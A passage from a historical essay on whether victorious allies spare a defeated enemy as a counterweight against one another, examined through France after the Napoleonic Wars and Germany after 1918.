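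The terms were close to ideal for Austria if it wanted a power in the west to guard against Russia, and the allies adopted them at Austria's insistence. Henry Kissinger, in *A World Restored* (1957), interpreted Metternich's diplomacy this way, as an attempt to end the war before the collapse of France left Russia too strong. But Metternich had other reasons for the offer. The heir to the French throne was Emperor Francis's grandson, and Austria had gone bankrupt in 1811. The allied armies were tired, and British envoys reported that autumn that all the continental governments were inclined to peace.

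Metternich also claimed in his memoirs that he had added the natural frontiers to the offer to separate Napoleon from the French nation and to work on the feelings of his army. If so, he expected a refusal and wanted to profit from it. The claim suited him, because by then no allied statesman would have liked to admit seriously offering Napoleon the Rhine. Lord Liverpool, the British prime minister, thought Metternich a man "who considers all policy as consisting in finesse and trick." Historians still disagree about how sincere the offer was. Austria's behaviour in the months after the offer is better evidence than anything Metternich wrote later.

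Napoleon's first reply named a place for a peace conference but did not accept the terms. On 2 December he told his foreign minister, Caulaincourt, to accept them, but by then it was too late, because the allies could see how weak he was and Britain had become alarmed. Lord Aberdeen, the British envoy to Austria, had sat in on the interview with Saint-Aignan and let the offer go forward. But the natural frontiers would have left Antwerp, across the sea from England, in French hands, and Castlereagh had written to Aberdeen in November that Antwerp was especially important to British safety. The French also thought Britain was willing to discuss maritime rights, which Castlereagh had ordered his envoys to keep out of any negotiation. Castlereagh had approved of Aberdeen's conduct at the end of November, but a week later he ordered him to protest in writing against the French reply.

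Austria wanted France as a counterweight to Russia, but a France large enough to worry Russia would also worry Britain. Austria could not decide France's size alone, because it needed British money to fight the war and British consent to end it.

The allies made their moderation public on 1 December, when they declared that they wanted France to be "great, strong and happy." They hoped to weaken French readers' loyalty to Napoleon, so the declaration is poor evidence of what any allied government privately wanted.

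### Châtillon and Chaumont

Castlereagh went to the continent because he thought the allies needed a "central authority." Their armies had already crossed the Rhine when he arrived in January 1814. On 5 February the allies opened talks with Caulaincourt at Châtillon-sur-Seine and offered France roughly the frontiers it had before the revolutionary wars, without Belgium or the Rhineland.

Austria then acted as a weaker ally would if it feared too complete a victory. Its commander, Schwarzenberg, held his army back while the Russians and Prussians pressed on towards Paris. Austria wavered over the alliance and sought an armistice twice in late February. Castlereagh protested to Metternich in writing about the first attempt. Like Metternich, though, he was not keen on marching to Paris regardless of the consequences, and he had a stormy meeting with the Tsar at Troyes after the Tsar interrupted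 the talks.

The Austrians also knew that Tsar Alexander's candidate for the French throne was Bernadotte, a former marshal of Napoleon's who had become crown prince of Sweden. The plan would have bound France to Russia after the war. A France that owed its ruler to the Tsar would have been worse for Austria than a weak one, much as an Athens with a Spartan garrison had been a danger to Thebes.

Napoleon ruined the Austrian policy himself. He won several battles in the second week of February and told Caulaincourt to sign nothing. When his advisers begged him to accept the Châtillon terms, he answered that his coronation oath forbade him to give up French territory, and he was convinced that the French would not keep an emperor who had lost Belgium. Austria could hold back its army but could not make Napoleon accept a France of the size it needed. The talks broke up in March.

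By then the four powers had signed the Treaty of Chaumont, a project Castlereagh had been pushing since September. Alexander had set conditions and tried to move the negotiation to London, and Metternich had been reluctant too. The treaty is dated 1 March, though the powers signed it on the 9th. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field, and Britain added £5 million in subsidies for the year's campaign. All four agreed not to make separate peaces, and to go on protecting Europe against France for twenty years after the war.

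The Treaty of Chaumont gave Austria some of what it had hoped to get from a strong Napoleon. As long as the allies expected France to attack again, Russia would need Austrian troops, and Austria would have a claim to be heard. But the four powers had promised one another help only against France, so the treaty did not protect Austria from Russia.

Paris surrendered on the night of 30 March and Napoleon abdicated within two weeks. The first Peace of Paris, in May, left France with its 1792 borders under the restored Bourbon king, Louis XVIII, and required no indemnity. He even kept most of the paintings and statues that French armies had brought home.

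### Poland and Saxony

In August 1814, less than three months after the peace, Castlereagh asked the Duke of Wellington, the new ambassador in Paris, to find out where the French stood on Poland. Castlereagh also visited Louis and his foreign minister, Talleyrand, on his way to the congress at Vienna.

Alexander's army held the Duchy of Warsaw, and he meant to turn most of it into a kingdom of Poland with himself as king. Prussia, which had once ruled much of that land, would instead take Saxony, whose king had stayed on Napoleon's side too long. According to Castlereagh, Alexander consistently said that he would give Prussia what it needed but would not give Austria a single village, since he had conquered the duchy and had 480,000 men to keep it.

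This contradicted the promise Alexander had made at Reichenbach, when he still needed Austria. In a memorandum of November 1814 he argued that the treaty dated from a time when Napoleon might yet have accepted Austrian mediation, and that its terms had to change with the results of the war. In Webster's summary, he added that diplomatic history contained more than one treaty that a party "will not consider as binding because of a change of circumstances." This is an unusually plain account of a commitment problem from the stronger side. Alexander also had a fair point, since the other allies had made large gains too and Russia had done much of the fighting.

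Castlereagh tried to unite Austria and Prussia against Alexander. Under his plan, Austria would let Prussia have Saxony, and in return Prussia would join Austria in a formal protest over Poland. Castlereagh even asked Wellington to persuade the French to give up the king of Saxony. The plan nearly worked, but Alexander talked to the king of Prussia, who overruled his chancellor, Hardenberg. Prussia was much weaker than Russia and would have a long border with it, but like Masinissa with Rome, it preferred the land, and Alexander was offering it Saxony.

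Austria now faced Russians at Cracow and Prussians at Dresden. Many of its officers and some ministers thought it better to risk war. Metternich told Hardenberg that no Austrian minister could sign away Poland, Saxony and the fortress of Mainz together. The British cabinet did not want Castlereagh to risk war. Liverpool thought even a short peace was worth having, because within two or three years the Bourbons would be more secure and the Dutch would have an army and the beginnings of a defended frontier. Lord Bathurst, the secretary for war, instructed Castlereagh not to involve Britain in hostilities on any account.

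Castlereagh proposed bringing in France. Liverpool would not promise a joint armed mediation, but on 23 December he approved a "rapprochement". One of his reasons was that Alexander, with his Polish gains secured, might win French support by giving France what it wanted elsewhere. France could side with either camp, so Britain and Austria had to take it as a partner partly to stop Russia from doing so.

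On Christmas Eve Castlereagh reported a two-hour argument with the Prussians and Alexander's Polish adviser, Prince Czartoryski. He had told them that if Prussia took all of Saxony, a French army might enter Germany to attack Prussia and a Russian army to defend it. He and Metternich then insisted on admitting France to the formal talks on Saxony. The Prussians answered with threats, and on 3 January 1815 Castlereagh signed a secret defensive alliance with Austria and France. Each of the three promised the others 150,000 men if anyone attacked them over the proposals they had agreed on. *Mémoires du prince de Talleyrand* includes the letters in which Talleyrand sent the treaty to Louis and told him that the coalition was dissolved for ever. The political scientist William Riker later used these events as an example of winners who fall out once they have nobody left to beat.

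Less than ten months after Chaumont, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty promising to fight Russia and Prussia alongside France, which all four had just defeated. It is the best case in European history of a beaten enemy proving useful to a weaker ally, though it is less clear how much the treaty itself achieved. Because it was secret, it could not deter Russia and Prussia. On the day he signed it, Castlereagh reported that Prussia had already given way over admitting France to the negotiations, and he had thought since Christmas Eve that a settlement was becoming more likely. The Russians and Prussians could see Talleyrand sitting with Austria and Britain, though, and that probably mattered more than the treaty.

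France also worked only partly as a counterweight. In February Prussia settled for about two fifths of Saxony, but Alexander kept most of the Duchy of Warsaw. Austria had wanted France chiefly as a check on Russia, but France proved more useful against Prussia. Austria also raised its demands once it had the alliance, and Castlereagh spent late January persuading Metternich to lower them.

Napoleon escaped from Elba and was back in Paris by 20 March 1815. Castlereagh soon warned Wellington that Napoleon had probably found the French copy of the secret treaty. Napoleon sent it to Alexander. According to Metternich, Alexander confronted him with it and then threw it in the fire. The four powers had already renewed the Chaumont alliance on 25 March. Their common enemy was dangerous again, and they stopped quarrelling about Saxony.

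### What France's neighbours wanted

After Waterloo, in June 1815, the allies were much less forgiving. According to *An Imperial Affair*, de Graaf's (2019) study of the occupation, they sent some 1.2 million soldiers into France, including 320,000 Austrians, 310,000 Prussians, 250,000 Russians and 128,000 British.

On 24 July Castlereagh wrote from Paris that the states bordering on France wanted strong measures, "even to the extent of a partial dismemberment." He named the king of the Netherlands, the Prussians ("loudly"), the Bavarians and the Württembergers. He thought they all wanted both safer frontiers and more land. A plan by the Prussian general Knesebeck would have taken Lille and the whole of Alsace and Lorraine. Austria asked for less, wanting either to detach the outer line of fortresses facing Belgium or to dismantle Lille. It also wanted to give Landau to Germany and pull down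 the defences of Strasbourg and Huningue.

Some of the allies were in no hurry to finish. Prussia's finance minister put the allied force at 900,000 men, at a cost to France of at least three francs per man per day. As long as the troops stayed, these allies fed and clothed their armies at French expense and also collected British subsidies. Castlereagh thought money was also why they wanted French fortresses. Part of the French indemnity was to pay for new fortifications along France's borders, mainly in the Netherlands, so every fortress France handed over would leave more of the indemnity for the allies to spend.

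On 24 August Castlereagh wrote of his suspicion that Prussia meant to place Hanover and the Netherlands between itself and France and to give the Dutch king part of French Flanders. He reasoned that France would never forgive the loss, so both states would need Prussian protection, and Prussia could demand what it wanted in return. In this scheme a strong state uses an angry enemy to keep weaker allies dependent. Castlereagh quoted no Prussian document that proves this intention, and he was arguing for a softer peace at the time. But his account shows that he had thought carefully about how a surviving enemy can be useful to a stronger ally.

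The Dutch and the smaller German states do not seem to have worried about becoming dependent. Castlereagh complained that they had "no dread of a kick from the lion" and expected the great powers to protect their gains forever. He asked Baron Gagern, who had come to Paris to press the Dutch claims, how his king would like the French fortresses without a British guarantee. Castlereagh noted that Gagern immediately became less eager to have them.

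### The case for leaving France whole

The push for leniency came from two men in Paris, who had to persuade the British government as well as their allies. In July 1815 Liverpool told Castlereagh that the public wanted to take back the principal conquests of Louis XIV, and that the gentler peace of 1814 had been a complete disappointment. If the allies could not agree on that, his minimum was to hold part of the French frontier for five or seven years while the Dutch built fortresses at French expense.

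Wellington set out his reasons in a letter of 11 August, which FutureLearn's *Stability for France after the Battle of Waterloo* prints in full. He admitted that France was too strong for the rest of Europe, but argued that the allies had no just right to take much from Louis XVIII because they had let him join their March treaty against Napoleon. The Prussian diplomat Humboldt had argued that the French forfeited any protection when they accepted Napoleon back. Wellington replied that the allies would never have reached Paris within a fortnight, after a single battle, if most of the people had been against them.

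Wellington argued mainly that a large cession would not end the war. If Louis refused and appealed to his people, they would stop quarrelling and the allies would face a united country. If he agreed, the French would wait for a chance to recover what they had lost. After the far smaller humiliation of 1814, the French had talked only of winning back the Rhine, and each ally had kept half the army it had pledged at Chaumont in the field. Wellington thought that stationing soldiers in France for a few years would give the same security and support the king while he built a new army, and the soldiers would then go home. Humboldt had cited the French occupation of Prussia as a warning. Wellington answered that Napoleon had occupied Prussia for plunder and with a further war in mind.

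In a second paper he pointed out that France's strength lay in its population and money as well as its fortresses. The Dutch would gain fortresses they didn't have the men to defend, and France would have a just cause for war. If the allies meant to weaken France, he wrote, they should take its people and revenues too.

In a memorandum of 12 August, Castlereagh also argued that occupying France would give the allies a shared duty and so keep Europe "in a continued state of alliance." If each neighbour annexed its own part of France, the others would have little reason to help defend that territory. His plan relied on joint supervision of the defeated enemy to hold the allies together, much as they had expected the French threat to do when they signed at Chaumont.

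For the question of motive, the most interesting passage is in a letter Castlereagh wrote to Liverpool five days later, marked private and confidential. He wrote that the government had to choose whether to "play a game with any portion of France, or against France collectively." Near the end he added that if the allies could restrain France for some years and bring it back to ordinary habits, France at its existing size might prove "a useful rather than a dangerous member of the European system", given the growth of other states "and especially of Russia."

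This letter is nearly the evidence a historian would hope for. Castlereagh was writing privately, before the allies settled the terms, and he named an ally as a reason for leaving the enemy whole. But he gave that reason one clause in a long letter, as a possibility he could not rule out. He wrote far more about the risk of another French war and the need to keep Louis on his throne. Britain, protected by its navy, did not need France to survive a quarrel with Russia. His concern about an ally was for the general balance of power, close to what Hume had recommended, and it was probably not his main motive.

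The cabinet accepted Castlereagh's plan on 23 August, though it still hoped the fortifications of Lille and Strasbourg would be dismantled. It gave up that hope after his half-brother, Lord Stewart, went to London to explain the difficulties.

### Did Russia want France strong?

Many Prussians suspected that Alexander was protecting France for his own purposes. Some thought he wanted France as an ally, and the British and Austrians half believed this. In his dispatch of 24 July Castlereagh guessed that the Tsar wished to "keep up a connexion" with France and not see it sink too low. He added that Metternich feared that Russia and France would become too close if Russia took the lead in conciliating the French. A month later Castlereagh told the cabinet that he wanted to share with Alexander the credit for supporting Louis, since too close a union of France and Russia would be a serious evil.

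Alexander had backed Bernadotte in 1814, and in September 1815 the Duke of Richelieu, who had governed Odessa for him, replaced Talleyrand as head of the French government. But the British envoy at Vienna had found Alexander very hostile to the Bourbons as late as April 1815, and the Tsar was not an obvious patron for them that summer.

In Davis's version, he wanted to use the French threat to keep Austria and Prussia in line. This fits the geography well, because France could threaten the Rhineland but could hardly reach Russia without first crossing Germany.

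His conduct over the terms fits neither version well. In July he disliked any permanent loss of French territory and would rather have dismantled fortresses than garrisoned them. After discussion he changed his mind and put his name to a paper favouring occupation, though Webster says the paper was largely the work of Castlereagh and Wellington. He backed the return to the frontiers of 1790 and supported setting aside a third of the indemnity for fortifications against France, although none of them would protect Russia. He also halted his second army on its way to France and asked for a quick settlement. If he had wanted France to frighten Germany, he would probably not have helped the Germans and the Dutch to fortify themselves.

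Castlereagh was pleased with his handling of the Tsar and may have exaggerated how easily he had won him over. The Russian archives would be a better place than British dispatches to look for signs of a plan. On the evidence here, the Prussians were probably right that Alexander could safely be generous because Russia was far from France, and that he enjoyed French gratitude. They had much less reason to think that he wanted a French army on the Rhine.

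### Why the weaker neighbours were harsh

The dispatches show that the harshest demands on France in 1815 came from states that could not have defended themselves against it alone, while Britain and Russia, the most powerful allies, resisted those demands. This is nearly the opposite of a popular account, in which the smaller victors preserved France to protect themselves from the larger ones.

The three-power arithmetic assumes that the stronger ally will be the greater danger to the weaker one after victory. This was not true for the Dutch and the south Germans, because France had overrun them repeatedly within living memory and Russia was far away. They also expected Britain and the other great powers to protect them whatever they took, so they did not need France as a counterweight. Prussia bordered Russia, but it had just gained half of what it wanted in Saxony with Russian support.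 Austria, which had reasoned like a weaker ally in 1813 and 1814, asked for less than Prussia but still wanted French fortresses demolished.

The form of the leniency also does not fit an ally that spared France in order to stay needed. In 1815 the allies broke up Napoleon's army and left France its territory, as they would if they feared French resentment more than a shortage of French soldiers. They did expect Louis to build a new army, and Wellington hoped that in time the king would "take his fair share in the concerns of Europe," but this was planned for some years later, after a period of supervision.

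Historians disagree about how far this was a balance of power. Kissinger presented the settlement as an equilibrium that France had to be strong enough to join and willing to accept as legitimate. Paul Schroeder, in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), denied that balancing kept the peace after 1815. He argued that Britain and Russia were too strong for anyone to balance, and that peace depended on their restraint and on rules the other powers accepted. De Graaf describes the occupation as four empires managing a country together, with lesser allies shut out. Schroeder's account better explains the summer of 1815, when the two strongest powers restrained the rest, but Kissinger's better explains Vienna six months earlier, when Britain and Austria plainly used France to balance Russia and Prussia.

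### The terms, and the end of the occupation

The other allies made Prussia compromise. In September it was still asking for 1,200 million francs in indemnities, twice what they proposed, as well as Luxembourg and the French fortress of Saarlouis. It accepted their figure in exchange for their support for its claim to Saarlouis. Having granted Prussia one piece of old French territory, the allies felt obliged to ask for others, including Condé and Givet for the Dutch.

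Castlereagh called on Louis later that month and found him angry about this. The king objected most to surrendering land that had been French before the Revolution, but a separate charge for building fortresses against France also insulted him. Castlereagh told him that the allies were willing to call the charge something else, provided he paid it.

The second Peace of Paris, signed on 20 November 1815, took back almost everything France had gained since 1790, along with five fortresses, including Saarlouis and Landau. France kept Condé, Givet, Alsace and Lorraine. It had to pay an indemnity of 700 million francs and support 150,000 allied soldiers under Wellington for up to five years, though the occupation could end after three. On the same day the four powers renewed their alliance.

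France lost little land but owed a total of 1,893 million francs by de Graaf's count, including the cost of the occupation and debts to private creditors. She writes that, of the war debts victors imposed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, only Germany's after 1918 was larger in absolute terms. The foreign troops also did less to calm the French than Wellington had promised, and allied reports suggested that French resentment grew over time. In 1816, when the royalist chamber of deputies threatened to reject the budget that would pay the indemnity, Wellington warned Louis that he might have to call Europe to arms again.

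Louis dissolved the chamber that September, and Wellington sent 30,000 men home the following February, partly as a reward. Loans from the banks of Baring in London and Hope in Amsterdam then allowed France to pay the indemnity early. At a congress in Aachen in the autumn of 1818, the allies agreed to withdraw the remaining troops two years before the limit and invited France to join them.

The weaker neighbours had little say in any of this. A council of ministers from the four powers ran the occupation from Paris and refused membership to the other allies who asked for it. In 1816 Metternich and Richelieu, the French prime minister, were worried about French exiles publishing in Brussels, and they got the council to put pressure on the king of the Netherlands. The king, who had asked for part of France a year earlier, understood that he might face joint military action from his own allies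 unless he restrained the press, and his parliament passed new laws on deportation. London ended the campaign by reminding the ministers in Paris that they were not a council "for the management of the affairs of the world."

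## Germany after the two world wars

On 3 October 1918 a new German government asked President Woodrow Wilson for peace on the basis of his Fourteen Points, which required Germany to give up its conquests but left it a great power. The Allies could grant an armistice or fight their way into Germany, which most of their generals expected to take well into 1919.

Waiting would have strengthened the United States more than anyone else. It had entered the war in April 1917 with a small army, but by October 1918 it had nearly two million soldiers in France and planned to have 3.36 million there by the following June. Britain and France, meanwhile, were running out of men. But the Americans still depended on their partners. They needed 6,610 field guns by mid-1919, and American factories were due to supply only 40 of them. British ships carried many of the American troops. In late September the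 prime minister, David Lloyd George, told his shipping minister to promise no more tonnage until the Americans settled where their soldiers would fight, but the minister ignored him. Britain had considerable leverage over the United States that autumn and could expect to have less in a year.

### Smuts's warning

Jan Smuts, a South African general who had fought the British in the Boer War and now sat in their War Cabinet, drew that conclusion. On 23 and 24 October he gave his colleagues two papers urging a quick and moderate peace. Historians report that he thought another year of war would let the United States dictate the settlement. Woodward (1981) supports this reading in *The Imperial Strategist* and quotes part of the October memorandum. Smuts feared that the "centre of gravity" would shift to Wilson in 1919. "Diplomatic dictator" is Woodward's paraphrase, but Smuts said much the same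 to the British war leaders. He told them that if they beat Germany "to nothingness", they would have to beat Europe to nothingness too. America would rise as Europe went down, until it could "dictate to the world in naval, military, diplomatic, and financial matters."

He had given a similar warning in August, when he told the War Cabinet that Germany would certainly lose if the war lasted long enough, but that by then the British Empire might be "a second-class power compared with America and Japan."

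These private statements are good evidence of motive, but fear of America can't have been his original reason for wanting a limited victory. On 23 March 1917, two weeks before the United States declared war, he argued against trying to defeat Germany completely, mainly because he thought the Allies could not do it.

In the October memorandum, Smuts also expected a chain of weak new states from Finland to Turkey. Germany might police them at first and then, within a generation or two, control them. On this argument, fighting on would eventually make Germany stronger.

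His private letters, in the selection edited by Hancock and van der Poel, give different reasons again. In August 1918 he told his wife that he wanted an early, reasonable peace because years more fighting might set back the whole of civilization. He also thought it would be criminal to make peace before the Germans admitted they had lost. In October he was furious with Wilson over an "idiotic" letter to the Germans, but his letters that autumn do not mention American power as a reason to stop fighting. On the night the Germans accepted the armistice, he told a friend that he had just urged Lloyd George to send food to the starving people of the continent.

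Smuts may well have believed all of this. Ministers were more likely to listen to an argument about the rank of the empire they governed, while his wife and his Quaker friends would have cared more about the bloodshed. Hyslop's *Jan Smuts and the World Counter-Revolution 1917-1923* also places him in the struggle against revolution. In April 1919 the victors sent him to Budapest to negotiate with Béla Kun's communist government.

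Britain was also an unusual weaker ally, because it still had the largest navy in the world and Smuts feared losing influence, not an American invasion. The mistrust was mutual. Soon after the war, American officers began work on what became War Plan Red, a plan for fighting the British Empire.

Smuts's papers seem to have had little effect. He relied on the army's gloomy view of the war and concluded that the Germans would never sign an armistice that amounted to surrender. He therefore wanted to offer moderate peace terms while the fighting continued. The Cabinet, which had received his views coolly in August, did not adopt this plan either. The Germans signed the armistice within three weeks.

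### The generals and the President

Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, told the Cabinet on 19 October that the German army could retire to its own frontier and hold it into 1919. He thought the French were worn out and the Americans needed at least a year to become a serious fighting force. His own infantry was 50,000 men short. He suggested asking Germany only to leave France, Belgium and Alsace-Lorraine and to return what it had taken from Belgium, because he doubted that it would accept harsher terms.

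Haig's reasoning had nothing to do with a future rival, and Lloyd George's had little to do with one. In the summer Lloyd George had wanted a clear military victory even more than good terms, because he thought Britain would otherwise soon have to fight Germany again. By October he doubted that the British or French public would face another campaign merely to make Germany give up its conquests in the east. When Wilson insisted on terms that would make it impossible for Germany to resume the war, Lloyd George was pleased, because accepting them would amount to a German surrender.

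Ferdinand Foch, the French marshal who commanded the Allied armies, wanted the Rhine and bridgeheads beyond it, and once he expected to get them, he saw no reason to keep fighting. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had represented the British Treasury at the peace conference, later drew attention to the secret minutes of the Allied discussions. In *A revision of the treaty*, he wrote that Foch told Wilson's envoy, Colonel Edward House, that such terms gave the Allies everything they could get from the greatest victory, so Foch had no right "to risk the life of a single man more."

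Only the American commander, John Pershing, wanted to press on. On 26 October, in the cable *General Pershing to Newton D. Baker* (1918), he was still proposing armistice terms, which included the Rhine and the surrender of all submarines. Four days later he urged the Allies to fight until Germany surrendered unconditionally. In *General Pershing to Adjutant General* (1918), he argued that an armistice would revive the German army's spirits and let it reorganise, and that victorious armies usually overestimate their enemy. He put the Allied advantage in riflemen at 37 per cent.

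Pershing's advice suited the ally that would gain most from another year of war, but he gave only military reasons for it, and hardly anyone listened. In 1929 *The Origins of the Peace*, in The Spectator, summarised an article by Charles Seymour, the editor of House's papers, who said that Clemenceau, the French prime minister, and Lloyd George had brushed Pershing's memorandum aside "with some contempt."

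Wilson wanted a milder armistice than his general did. In a cable of 28 October, *Woodrow Wilson to Colonel House* (1918), he asked for terms that would stop Germany from renewing the war but were otherwise as moderate as possible, because "too much success or security on the part of the Allies" would make a genuine peace settlement very difficult. As leader of the strongest ally, he did not want the others to feel so safe that they had less reason to accept his peace. Prussians had suspected Tsar Alexander of a similar motive in 1815, but without a document as clear as this one. Wilson did not want to leave Germany able to fight, though, so it would have been a weak restraint on anyone.

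On 6 October House (1918), in *Colonel House to Woodrow Wilson*, called the armistice that the Germans were asking for "impossible" and recommended "delay without seeming so." By the end of the month he had a different worry. In *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State*, House (1918) passed on the opinion of the American correspondents in Paris that the Allies meant to take the peace negotiations out of Wilson's hands. When the European leaders objected to parts of the Fourteen Points on 29 October, House hinted that the United States might have to settle with Germany without its allies. He could make this threat only because Germany had not yet surrendered. The Europeans accepted the Fourteen Points with two reservations, one on the freedom of the seas and one on compensation. On 1 November House reported that Clemenceau and Lloyd George were now as moderate "as Foch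 will permit", though the terms were still somewhat harsher than Wilson had asked for.

The terms of the armistice of 11 November 1918 were harsh. Germany had to withdraw its troops from all its territory west of the Rhine and from bridgeheads 30 kilometres deep at Cologne, Coblenz and Mainz. It also had to hand over all its submarines, much of its fleet and large quantities of guns. The German delegates objected that they would not have enough machine-guns left to fire on their own people if revolution spread. Foch answered that they would still have their rifles. The armistice spared Germany an invasion but left it unable to resist whatever peace followed.

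In October 1918 Britain was pivotal, since the Allies could hardly have invaded Germany without it. But neither Britain nor any other ally held back from the fighting to keep Germany strong, and Germany's collapse soon removed that option.

### The memorandum from Fontainebleau

Lloyd George made his plea for leniency in a memorandum on 25 March 1919, two months into the peace conference, after a weekend at Fontainebleau with his advisers. When the British government published it in 1922, the Press Association's report, *Mr Lloyd George's Ideals*, opened with his warning that it was comparatively easy to patch up a peace that would last a few decades, but much harder to write one that would not provoke a new struggle. He argued that the Allies might take Germany's colonies and reduce its forces to a police force and a fifth-rate navy, but the Germans would still find a way to take revenge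 if they felt unjustly treated. He particularly disliked placing more than two million Germans under Polish rule.

The greatest danger he named was that Germany might side with the Russian Bolsheviks and put its resources and organising ability at their service. He thought a harsh peace would make that more likely.

Lloyd George also worried about quarrels among the victors. He wrote that the League of Nations would be "a sham and a mockery" unless Britain, the United States, France and Italy first agreed not to build up fleets and armies against one another. A weaker ally might try to solve this problem by keeping the common enemy armed, but Lloyd George wanted to solve it by agreement and to disarm the Germans first.

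Other British officials were more openly suspicious of France. Lord Curzon, who became foreign secretary in 1919, told a committee in December 1918 that France might be the great power Britain had most to fear in future, though he was talking mainly about the Middle East. Jaffe, in *Peace conference policy*, describes British policy-makers in Paris who feared that British interests would suffer if the peace temporarily weakened Germany too much or permanently alienated it. Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the Cabinet, wanted terms that would help build a barrier against Bolshevism. General Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army, also considered Bolshevism a greater danger than Germany.

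Clemenceau replied that it was an illusion to think moderate terms would appease Germany, as Press Association's *Perils of the Peace* reported when the papers came out in 1922. He added that Britain had already secured what it wanted, including the German colonies and fleet, and that Lloyd George was proposing to satisfy the Germans by softening the terms that protected continental countries. On 27 March Clemenceau reminded Wilson and Lloyd George that the ocean protected America and that even Napoleon had been unable to reach England. France had no such protection and would suffer for any mistake.

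He had a point. Woodward records that Curzon, a British minister, had privately conceded it in May 1917, when he wrote that Britain could hardly suggest moderate terms to its allies because they would have to make most of the territorial sacrifices. In 1815, too, Britain had argued for leniency while France's neighbours wanted French fortresses.

### What Germany lost

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed on 28 June 1919, limited its army to 100,000 volunteers, with no tanks, aircraft or general staff. Its navy could have up to 15,000 men but no submarines. Germany lost about 13 per cent of its territory and a tenth of its people. Allied troops were to occupy the west bank of the Rhine for up to fifteen years, leaving in three stages, and Germany could never station soldiers there or within 50 kilometres east of the river. In 1921 the Allies set reparations at 132 billion gold marks,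 but they expected to collect only about 50 billion.

The limit on Germany's army is the best test of whether Britain was keeping Germany as a counterweight to France, and it suggests that Britain was not. A government with that aim would have left Germany an army that the French had to take seriously, but Lloyd George led the demand to abolish German conscription. Foch had proposed a larger German army of men serving one year each. When the British insisted on long-serving professionals, he asked for a much smaller number because he feared they could one day train a mass army. France ended up with by far the strongest army in western Europe.

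Clemenceau made concessions too. Foch had wanted to detach the Rhineland from Germany and hold the river permanently. According to *Lloyd George at the Conference*, the deadlock ended when Britain and the United States offered to defend France if Germany attacked it, and Clemenceau in return dropped his claims to a Rhine frontier and an independent Rhineland. He also accepted the League of Nations and agreed that Danzig would become a free city instead of going to Poland.

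France gave up a military frontier on the Rhine in return for a promise of future protection, which exposed it to the commitment problem. The American and British guarantee treaties were ready on the day Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles, but the United States Senate rejected the Versailles treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920, and never voted on the guarantee. The British promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too. France was left with the treaty limits on Germany and allies that no longer urgently needed it. This fits quite well with Phillips and Wolford's finding that a dangerous loser makes the winners' promises more credible, since a disarmed Germany gave American senators little reason to worry about French security.

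### Italy changes its mind

Italy was the weakest of the four main victors, and its leaders turned against the settlement within a year. Its gains had come from Austria-Hungary, which no longer existed, and it had no border with Germany. It had quarrelled with its allies over Fiume, an Adriatic port that Wilson would not let it have. It also needed coal, loans and export customers from abroad. Francesco Saverio Nitti, who became prime minister in June 1919, wanted Germany to recover economically and rejoin European politics.

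Nitti's best chance came in the spring of 1920. German troops entered the demilitarised Ruhr to put down a workers' rising, and the French responded by occupying Frankfurt, which angered London and Rome. At the Allied conference in San Remo that April, Nitti sided with Lloyd George against the French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand. *Peaceless Europe* (Nitti, 1922) quotes a French writer who told Nitti and Lloyd George that they needed France as France needed them. Nitti replied warmly about the dangers the countries had shared. The book also made the whole Fontainebleau memorandum public for the first time.

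Nitti seems to fit the theory better than Lloyd George, since Italy was a weaker ally and Nitti wanted a less submissive Germany to offset French influence. But he had so many economic reasons for the same policy that it is hard to tell how much the balance of power mattered to him. He did not try to restore Germany's army. He fell from office in June 1920, and Italy could not have softened the treaty alone, because France had the troops on the Rhine.

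### Bolshevism, trade and the balance of power

Allied decisions show more evidence of fear of Bolshevism than of fear of any ally. The State Department text of the armistice gave the Allies free access through Danzig and the Vistula to supply the eastern territories that Germany was evacuating. Another clause left German troops in former Russian territory until the Allies decided they should leave, which kept them between the Bolsheviks and the new states. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, suggested making the Germans leave a third of their weapons in the east, presumably for use against the Bolsheviks, but Foch thought that unrealistic.

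In a discussion published in the State Department's conference records, Clemenceau said he feared both Bolshevism and an imperial Russia. Wilson expected Bolshevism to collapse but thought an imperial Russia might last. He added that nothing in the treaty prevented Germany from forming a powerful industrial and commercial union with Russia.

Trade mattered too, above all to the British, who wanted their German customers back but were not always lenient. Lloyd George had won an election in December 1918 on promises to make Germany pay, and at the conference he added war pensions to the reparations claim, which raised Britain's share.

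The victors' fear of Germany outweighed all of these motives when they wrote the military terms. In 1918 and 1919 Smuts clearly reasoned about balancing power against an ally, and Curzon did so more vaguely, but the terms allowed Germany no extra divisions as a result.

Concern for the balance of power had more effect later. In 1923 the British government approved a home air force of 52 squadrons, with France in mind as the possible attacker. That year it also refused to support France and Belgium when they occupied the Ruhr to collect reparations. At Locarno in 1925 Britain promised to defend France against a German attack and Germany against a French one. This policy balanced a former enemy against a former ally, although many British ministers simply wanted to ease tensions between them.

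### Why Germany came back

People who blame leniency for Germany's return as an enemy usually start with the armistice. The German army marched home without having lost a battle on German soil, and nationalists could claim that socialists and Jews had betrayed it. Pershing had predicted something similar. An invasion in 1919 might have made the defeat harder to deny, but it would have killed perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. It's also far from certain that it would have silenced nationalists who already ignored the defeats Haig's army had inflicted on the Germans since August 1918.

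In 1919, Keynes made the best-known case against a harsh peace, arguing that reparations would ruin Germany and then Europe. The treaty did give every German party a grievance. But the German economy recovered well between 1924 and 1929, with the help of American loans, and Germany had paid only about 20 billion marks when reparations ended in 1932. Hitler's party won under 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and became the largest party in 1932. The Depression explains that change better than the treaty, which was the same in both years.

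The French historian Jacques Bainville complained in 1919 that the peace was too gentle for how harsh it was. It left more than 60 million Germans resentful and united, next to about 39 million French and, to the east, small new states on former Russian and Austro-Hungarian land. The treaty needed constant enforcement by countries that wanted to stop paying for it.

The Allies stopped enforcing the Versailles limits on Germany quite early. Their arms inspectors left in January 1927, and the last occupation troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years ahead of schedule. When Hitler announced conscription in 1935, nobody acted to stop him. That June, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. It did not consult France, whose security had rested on the limits Britain was waiving. In March 1936 Hitler sent some 20,000 soldiers into the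 Rhineland. France had a much stronger army but would not move without British support, which Britain refused.

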